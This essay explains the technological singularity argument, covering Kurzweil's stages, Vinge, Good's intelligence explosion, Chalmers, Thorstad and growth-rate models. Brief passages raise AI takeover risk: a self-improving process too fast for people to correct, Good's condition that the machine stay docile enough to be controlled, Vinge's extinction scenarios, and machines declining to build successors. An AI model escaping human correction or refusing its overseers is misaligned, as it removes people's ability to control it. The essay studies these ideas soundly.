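# Self-improving computers as a route to human-machine merging, radically longer lives and stellar energy

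## What the argument claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes too fast for unaided people to follow. In the version the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous, computers learn to design better computers, and the resulting acceleration lets people join their brains to machines, live without a fixed limit on their lifespan and use the energy of a star. Mathematicians, physicists and science-fiction writers proposed most of these ideas separately in the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought several together in 1993, and Kurzweil arranged them as stages of a single process in a 2001 essay and a 2005 book.

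### The steps

Without its dates, the argument has six steps.

1. Machines reach human skill at designing machines.
2. Each generation of machines designs a better one, in less time than the generation before it needed.
3. The intelligence that results solves problems of engineering and biology that have defeated people.
4. People join with it, through devices that link the brain to computers.
5. People stop dying of old age.
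6. The joined civilisation draws on the energy of its star.

Step 2 is usually called recursive self-improvement. A system improves its successor, which is then better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine ability that this process would cause.

Step 2 needs step 1 but does not necessarily follow from it. Machines could match human engineers and then find each improvement harder than the last, so that their extra ability only kept progress at its old pace. Step 3 needs a further premise, that slow thinking limits progress in engineering and biology. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, and concludes that one year would be like a millennium. At a factor of a million, he says, an hour would bring a century of progress.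 A million hours is about 114 years, so the calculation is based only on speed of thought. It leaves out whatever does not speed up with thought, such as waiting for people to age in a trial of an anti-ageing drug, or building a factory.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) offers a partial reply: people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads first, and machines that ran such trials much faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Everything after step 2 therefore depends heavily on how far simulation can replace experiment, which may differ between designing a chip and slowing ageing.

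The last three steps are more loosely connected. Step 3 is meant to bring them within decades, but each could happen without it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) counted the neural implants of his day as the start of step 4. He also allowed that biotechnology might reverse ageing before his preferred tool, the nanobot (a hypothetical robot no larger than a blood cell), was ready. Power collectors around a star would require launches, factories and an enormous amount of material, but not obviously a superhuman mind. Equally, machines could complete the first three steps while people stayed as they are or died out.

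Living forever may depend on the mental growth of step 4. Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating the same thoughts. If he was right, medicine alone could deliver a very long life, but not an unlimited one.

### Three kinds of growth

Much depends on how the pace changes between rounds of step 2. Suppose a machine's ability starts at 1 and doubles in the first four years.

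Suppose ability first doubles in four years. Under exponential growth, it rises by a constant percentage in each period, so every later doubling also takes four years. Under double exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially, with one doubling in the first four years, two in the next four, then four, then eight. Under finite-time growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings take four years, two years, one year and so on, and infinitely many of them take eight years in total. After *t* years, ability is 2^(t/4), 2^(2^(t/4) − 1) or 8/(8 − t) times its starting level, respectively.

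| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 12 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 16 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

For the first four years the columns barely differ, so a short run of data cannot show which kind of growth is under way. By year 16 the double exponential figure is about two thousand times the exponential one, but it is still finite, as is the figure for every later year. The finite-time column has no values after year 8. No real machine could reach infinite ability, so if a finite-time curve fits the past, something must change before the critical date.

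Kurzweil claims that growth is double exponential. His 2001 essay reports that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His 2005 book is a little less clear, because it explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which grows past every limit as x approaches zero and has the same shape as the finite-time column. Kurzweil then adds that he expects growth rates to stay finite, and that history would seem to break only for people too slow to keep up, while enhanced people would see steep but continuous growth.

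### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the conversation only one sentence.

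Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence. It is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and it gives no date or rate of growth and does not mention thinking machines. Kurzweil nevertheless presents the words as a quotation from von Neumann and finds exponential growth in them. Vinge more carefully called the passage a paraphrase. He thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge's own central idea was superhuman intelligence.

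The missing pieces appeared in the 1960s, in different fields, and none relied on the others. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines. Science-fiction writers imagined brains joined to computers; Vinge cites Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) and his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). The physicist Freeman Dyson in 1960 and the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964 considered civilisations that use a star's whole energy output and that astronomers might detect from far away.

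Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, links between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain directly. He then contrasted artificial intelligence with what he called intelligence amplification, meaning better networks and better links between people and machines.

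Vinge thought amplification very likely the easier route, since it starts from a mind that already works. Some of his suggestions were simple, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who depended on menu-driven devices. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new fast channel to the brain looked much harder still, and he wondered whether the electrodes would have to be present while an embryo's brain was forming. Under this plan, step 4 comes early and helps start the loop, reversing the order in the list above.

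The essay is still gloomy. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route, but he was not convinced, because enhanced people might form a sinister elite and would keep the deadly competitiveness that evolution gave them. He thought human extinction was possible and could imagine worse, such as minds of human ability serving as components of larger ones. He did not expect governments to prevent any of this, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

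Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, four years of that window remain. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and the world would have very powerful computers without runaway self-improvement.

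### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil gave these ideas a much longer history and a more optimistic ending. He divides the past and future of the universe into six epochs, each of which stores information in a new place and starts by using the methods of the one before. The first epoch, physics and chemistry, stores information in atoms; the second, biology, in DNA; the third, brains, in patterns of neural activity; and the fourth, technology, in hardware and software designs. The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation. A star's output would be among the first large supplies available, although Kurzweil refers to matter and energy in general in his opening chapter.

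As evidence that the epochs belong to one process, he plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and shows that the gaps between them shrink, from two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. To answer the objection that he chose the milestones himself, he adds a chart that combines fifteen lists by other people and shows the same trend. But everyone who compiled those lists lived at the recent end of the chart, and people remember recent events more fully and overestimate the importance of small ones. Some of the acceleration may come from this bias, and combining the lists does not remove it because they all share it.

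Kurzweil uses the merger to answer a common objection to endless acceleration, that people could not think fast enough to sustain it. He agrees that they could not, but says thinking will move to faster material. In his view, biological intelligence has a more or less fixed capacity, while the machine part of a joined mind would at least double in power each year and so come to dominate. He still regards the result as human civilisation. He also says people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

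He still holds this view. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he treats intelligent machines as one more way people expand who they are. According to the article, he advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, so he has an interest in the outcome. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you, and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. If she is right, steps 4 and 5 conflict, because the procedure that promises someone an unlimited life could kill them.

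### The conditional claim and the dated forecast

On the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine's conversation must be indistinguishable from a person's, and do basically anything a human can do. A machine could meet the first standard well before the second. He keeps to this schedule in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to its publisher, Penguin, the book predicts that machines will surpass human level by the end of the decade, that superintelligence will arrive during the 2030s, and that by 2045 brains will connect directly to AI, raising human intelligence a millionfold. TIME magazine also reports 2045 as his date for the merger.

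A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. If machines match a person in 2029 and are a million times as capable in 2045, their ability has to double roughly every ten months for sixteen years. There is no agreed unit for measuring such a doubling, but the figure shows that Kurzweil expects rapid and fairly steady improvement. Vinge thought instead that the human era might end within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or within a day or two.

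The six steps make a conditional claim: if machines can improve their successors in a loop that keeps gaining speed, then joined brains, unlimited lives and stellar energy become possible. The schedule is a separate forecast that the loop will start, that it will start on time, and that people will use it for these ends. Missed dates weaken the forecast but leave the conditional claim largely unaffected. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century, and missing that date did not refute his reasoning. The argument could also fail at its second step even if Kurzweil's first date is right, because machines might equal people in 2029 and then improve at an unremarkable pace.

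Researchers also study the loop as a source of catastrophe, which requires only the first three steps of the argument. Those steps describe how capable the machines become but leave open what the machines, or their owners, will do with that capability. A process too fast for people to follow is also hard for them to correct. Kurzweil himself grants that the Singularity would amplify destructive inclinations as well as creative ones. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes the sentence with this condition, but the epigraph in Kurzweil's 2005 book leaves the condition out.

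## Good's 1965 machine that designs better machines

The idea of machines designing better machines is best known from a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper mostly about how an artificial neural network might store and recall meanings. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so near the start he asked what it would be worth. His answer included the phrase "intelligence explosion".

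### Good's reasoning

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He left some steps unstated. With those added, his reasoning is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
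4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Every later machine can also design one better than itself, and does.
6. Machine intelligence therefore climbs rapidly and leaves people far behind.

Given Good's definition, the first four lines are sound, but the fifth does not follow from them. The definition compares machines only with people, so a machine designed by another machine may outdo every human designer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The sixth line introduces speed, which is absent from the others. A series of machines in which each was a thousandth better than the last and took ten years to design would satisfy the first five lines, but it would not be the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

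B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already imagined a similar progression. Engineers would first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to match a human baby, and then add a small percentage to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

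These are guesses about returns, meaning how much extra ability a given amount of extra effort produces, and Good had no data for them. They also concern the price of a bigger machine, which may have little to do with how hard it is to invent the next design.

The 1962 essay is more cautious than the famous paragraph. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had, not that growth would be infinite. He guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, his main hope was specially bred human geniuses. He also considered a machine that refuses to design its replacement, an idea he knew from science fiction, and replied that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

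### Chalmers's version

Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides it into three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
- **Extension:** if so, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, within decades of that.
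- **Amplification:** if so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, again within decades.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or unwillingness.

Chalmers supports equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. Extension depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to adjust it to produce geniuses. The designers of a learning algorithm, however, can probably improve it or train it for longer.

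Amplification is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. Chalmers supplies its missing premise with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design. Repeating this step enough times gives any level of intelligence.

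He also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain might produce a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement would never pass about 21 per cent.

Chalmers then distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level AI takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings in four years. The machines need only get faster, not more intelligent. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think that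 human brains are near the physical limit.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles break the loop of self-improvement: intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if improving the ability that drives the loop, such as programming, does not also improve the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters, prevent an explosion that would otherwise be possible. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects that if anything stops the explosion, it will be motivation. People may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may decline to build successors.

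### How much better, and how soon

Even if the proportionality thesis holds, the pace of improvement depends on how long each generation takes. If each machine is exactly 10 per cent better than the one before and every generation takes a year, the machines are 6.7 times as good after 20 years. If each generation takes 10 per cent longer than the last, because the design problems get harder, they are only about three times as good after the same period. If each takes about 9 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 11 years.

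The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its abilities in itself. A standard equation from the economics of innovation expresses that question:

dA/dt = g × A^e

*A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and *g* sets the starting pace. The exponent *e* (not the constant 2.718) is an elasticity, the percentage change in speed caused by a 1 per cent change in *A*. If *e* is 0.5, a technology that is 1 per cent better improves about 0.5 per cent faster, with researchers and computers held fixed. The growth *rate* is the speed divided by *A*, so it varies as A^(e − 1), which gives three regimes.

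- **Below 1:** the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **Equal to 1:** the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **Above 1:** the growth rate rises with *A*, and if *e* stays constant then *A* becomes infinite at a definite date.

If A starts at 1 and g is 0.07 a year, growth begins at 7 per cent in every case. For any *e* other than 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − e) × g × t)^(1/(1 − e)), where *t* is the time in years.

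| Year | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 28 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 33 | – |

With an elasticity *e* of 0.5, the first three doublings of *A* take 12, 17 and 24 years. With *e* = 1, each takes just under 10 years. With *e* = 1.5, they take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.2 years, and *A* becomes infinite after about 28.6 years. In all three cases, a machine designs a better machine, as Good described. Kurzweil's double exponential growth requires an elasticity that stays above 1 but falls towards it, which is why his curve never reaches infinity.

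In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same threshold, describing acceleration as self-sustaining when the elasticity is above 1. They cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of omitting this condition. They also point out that the elasticity may not stay constant in practice, so a technology could accelerate for some years and then slow down. They would consider even such a temporary acceleration notable.

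### What older industries show

Economists have measured something close to *e* outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity, and compares growth with research effort for a range of industries, products and firms. If a constant number of researchers could keep growth steady, *e* would be about 1, but the paper found that effort was rising substantially and research productivity was falling sharply. Conversable Economist (2020) notes that the number of researchers grows by multiples while productivity growth moves up and down by small amounts.

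Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study found that semiconductor research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

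These figures imply an elasticity *e* of about 0.8. Doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. The small difference between 0.8 and 1 compounds. If chip-makers had kept their research staff at its 1971 size, the same elasticity would have increased density roughly a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about three millionfold from doubling every two years.

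The estimate assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they partly duplicate each other's work, some of the 18-fold increase was wasted and the true elasticity is closer to 1. If doubling the staff raised progress by only 40 per cent, for example, the elasticity would be about 0.9, still below 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also find that progress did not keep itself accelerating without some additional feedback.

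### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses evidence of this kind to build the fullest case against the explosion. He is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts the strong claim that machine intelligence will accelerate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude.

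He begins by arguing that very fast growth rarely lasts, so anyone who predicts that it will needs strong evidence beyond a fast start. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

His central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Besides semiconductors, he cites medicine, where a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a low rate of decline becomes severe over many rounds of self-improvement, and the arithmetic supports him. If the first machine is 10 per cent better than its designer and every later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before (10 per cent, 9.5 per cent and so on),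 even an endless series of machines would level off at about seven times as good as the original designer.

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he helped to produce the computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, and they leave the thesis without much evidence, though they do not show that it is false.

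Thorstad makes a related criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort grows in step with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that resistance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes *e* equal to 2. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that chips improved under roughly constant effort. The 18-fold increase in researchers contradicts that assumption, and Thorstad concludes that resistance was rising.

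Thorstad's claim about computing power is weaker. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers warned that a change of scale can make the argument for an explosion succeed or fail. This evidence does not strongly favour either side until someone says which scale matters for designing AI.

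He also expects physical limits to slow growth. Transistors have shrunk to about ten times the width of an atom, chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had accepted that such limits exist. They disagree about whether the limits lie just above human ability or far beyond it, and the size of a transistor is little evidence either way.

Defenders had answered some of these points before Thorstad wrote, mainly by defending a weaker claim. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to another critic of Chalmers, says that an explosion requires "merely" that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers had likewise noted that proportionality only has to hold for certain kinds of system and over a limited range. A hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each, and the argument allows returns to diminish by any amount after that. This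 reply works against anyone who thinks the argument requires infinite growth, but it is much weaker against Thorstad, who objects that returns would diminish well within those 49 generations.

### When the machines are the researchers

A stronger reply is that AI differs from the industries Bloom and colleagues studied because an AI system that can do AI research adds to the research staff. Progress in AI therefore produces some of the effort that further progress requires. Chip-makers had to recruit their 18-fold increase in researchers from outside. Denser chips helped by running better design software, which the measured elasticity already includes, but they could not do a researcher's job.

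Cunningham and colleagues show how this changes the equation. In their model, better algorithms affect later progress along two paths. The first is the old one, in which existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. On the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. The strength of the second path is the product of its two elasticities, and the total is

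e = (direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research).

Suppose the direct effect is 0.8, as for chips, 1 per cent better algorithms make systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent. The second path, through capability, then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which brings the total to 1.1. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate as for semiconductors, but research effort now grows faster than the difficulty.

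Thorstad anticipated part of this. He says that the fish in a pond become harder to catch whoever is fishing, so replacing human researchers with machines does not remove the problem. He is right about the direct effect, which stays at 0.8 in the example. But the total could still reach 1 or more, because the second path adds more fishing, even though the fish are no easier to catch. The total depends on how strong that path is in practice. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that its strength is currently well below the level needed, though rising.

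Growth would also be undramatic if the total were just above 1. With e = 1.1 and growth starting at 7 per cent a year, *A* reaches 4.5 after 20 years, compared with 4.1 for exponential growth, and becomes infinite after about 143 years. Observers could live through the early decades of such an explosion without noticing it. A higher starting rate shortens these times in proportion.

The speed explosion is a much more extreme case of the second path, because doubling the speed doubles the research effort. Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of work, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If ideas got harder to find and each doubling needed 14 per cent more work than the last, as happened with chips, infinitely many would still fit into about four years and eight months.

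A bottleneck would slow growth far more. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the other tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In the speed explosion, that tenth might be the time needed to build a factory or run a test. A two-year design cycle could then never take less than about ten weeks, and growth would settle into an exponential with a doubling every ten weeks, which is still extremely fast. But if the time taken by that tenth also grew by 14 per cent with each doubling, the doublings would eventually lengthen again, and the elasticity would return to about 0.8, its value without machines doing research.

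The bottleneck in AI research could be human judgement about which experiments to run, if machines lack it, or it could be data or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that computing power might run short for running experiments, training new systems or operating the AI researchers themselves. How much a shortage matters depends on whether a smarter researcher can make do with fewer experiments. If so, self-improvement can continue on a fixed stock of computers. Otherwise, it can go only as fast as people build more computers, unless the AI systems earn enough to pay for them.

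The loop could also run at full strength but have little effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle in economic terms. A system could become much better at making AI training cheaper without being any better than its predecessor at designing a drug.

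## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He thinks this loop, which is slower than Good's, has been running since life began, whereas Good's starts only when a machine can outdo its human designers. Kurzweil (2020) gives computers as an example in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use workstations that work out many of the details.

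In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil states the law for evolution in general and treats technology as evolution's latest branch. DNA sped up evolution by giving living things a way to record what worked, and people sped it up again by using their tools to make better tools. He argues that better tools make growth exponential, and that it becomes double exponential because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

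### S-curves and five kinds of computer

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near its limit. He calls the basic method behind a technology a paradigm. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over and begins a new S-curve, and he expects progress across the whole series to remain exponential.

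Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He divides the machines into five paradigms. The first was electromechanical and included the punched-card machines used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses. Later machines used relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and from about 1958 integrated circuits, or chips. Moore's law describes only chips, and he expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

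He also explains that a successor tends to be ready because research money moves to possible replacements as a paradigm matures, and one of them is usually already working in a niche. By about 1960, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still hold a vacuum inside them, but transistors were already selling well in portable radios.

A series of S-curves produces sustained exponential growth only if each new paradigm arrives soon enough. Suppose each paradigm multiplies computing power by a thousand, which is about ten doublings. If every paradigm lasts 20 years, power doubles every two years on average. If they last 20, 40 and 80 years, the average doubling time rises from two years to four and then eight. The S-curves alone therefore don't determine the pace of growth, and Kurzweil needs his equations for that.

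### The basic model

Kurzweil uses two quantities. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

C1 and C2 are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. Knowledge then grows by a constant percentage, and so does power:

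V = V0 × e^(C1 × C2 × t)

Here V0 is the starting level of power and *e* is the constant 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law". He repeats both equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

The growth is exponential because Kurzweil assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, meaning that computers that are 1 per cent more powerful improve 1 per cent faster. Small changes to that number greatly change the result. If computing power starts by doubling every year, then after 14.4 years it reaches about 1,000 times its starting level with an elasticity of 0.9, about 22,000 times with an elasticity of 1, and infinity with an elasticity of 1.1. Kurzweil offers no measurement to support a value of 1.

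Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already assumed, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. Under this assumption, a constant number of people adding to knowledge at a steady pace produce Moore's law without any feedback from better computers.

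If computers create the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V^2. The elasticity is 2, and power becomes infinite at a definite date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) extended this result to every elasticity above 1. Kurzweil's "conservative" assumption therefore keeps his curve finite. Moravec's version also shows that steady exponential growth is weak evidence for the law, since such growth can occur when computers contribute nothing to their own improvement.

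### Adding money

Kurzweil's chart showed doubling times getting shorter, which the basic model cannot explain. He therefore added *N*, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate *r*. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by power:

dW/dt = C2 × N × V, where N = N0 × e^(r × t)

Replacing *V* with C1 × W and dividing by *W* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

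(1/W) × dW/dt = k × e^(r × t), where k = C1 × C2 × N0

The growth rate starts at *k* and itself rises exponentially. Adding it up over time gives:

V = V0 × e^((k/r) × (e^(r × t) − 1))

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil claimed. But Kurzweil printed a different solution in 2001:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t^2), an exponential of *t* squared. Its growth rate rises only in proportion to time. If the rate doubles between years 10 and 20, it doubles again only by year 40 and then by year 80, whereas under a double exponential it would double every ten years. The error does not affect his forecasts, which he took from a separate curve.

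A bigger problem is that the model's acceleration comes entirely from spending that is assumed to rise with time. If spending stays constant, growth is only exponential, so the model contains no self-sustaining acceleration. Kurzweil's verbal version of the law is stronger. In it, people spend more because computers have become more cost-effective, so spending should depend on computing power, *V*, rather than on time. If every 1 per cent rise in power brought just 0.1 per cent more spending, the elasticity would be 1.1 and growth would become infinite in finite time.

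### The fitted curve

To make his projections, Kurzweil fitted this curve to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, so the exponent is about 16 and the result is about 10^16 calculations per second.

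| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

Kurzweil puts the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches that figure late in 2023 and the total for ten billion brains in 2049.

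Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move these dates by only a few years. That is roughly right on his curve. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power than he estimates, the date moves from 2023 to 2032. But this depends on how steep the curve is. If computing power doubled every two years instead, the same error would delay the date by 20 years.

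The later forecasts depend far more on double exponential growth than the early ones do. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 of computing would match one human brain in about 2028 and ten billion brains in about 2068. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's chart also assumes simple neural-network calculations instead of conventional ones. He thought these would be at least 100 times cheaper, and estimated that the change brings the dates forward by about six years.

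The curve also conflicts with the model meant to explain it. The curve's growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year, and the model requires spending on computation to grow at the same 1.2 per cent. But spending rose far more than 3.4-fold between the era of a few census machines and the era of the home computer. If it had risen by 10 per cent a year, the doubling time in the model would have fallen from about four years in 1900 to under three hours in 2000. Extra money and computing power must therefore have added much less to knowledge than Kurzweil assumed.

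### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted figure concerns technology as a whole. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He gets this total by giving every decade the rate it reaches only at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

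Adding up the rate continuously gives a smaller total:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

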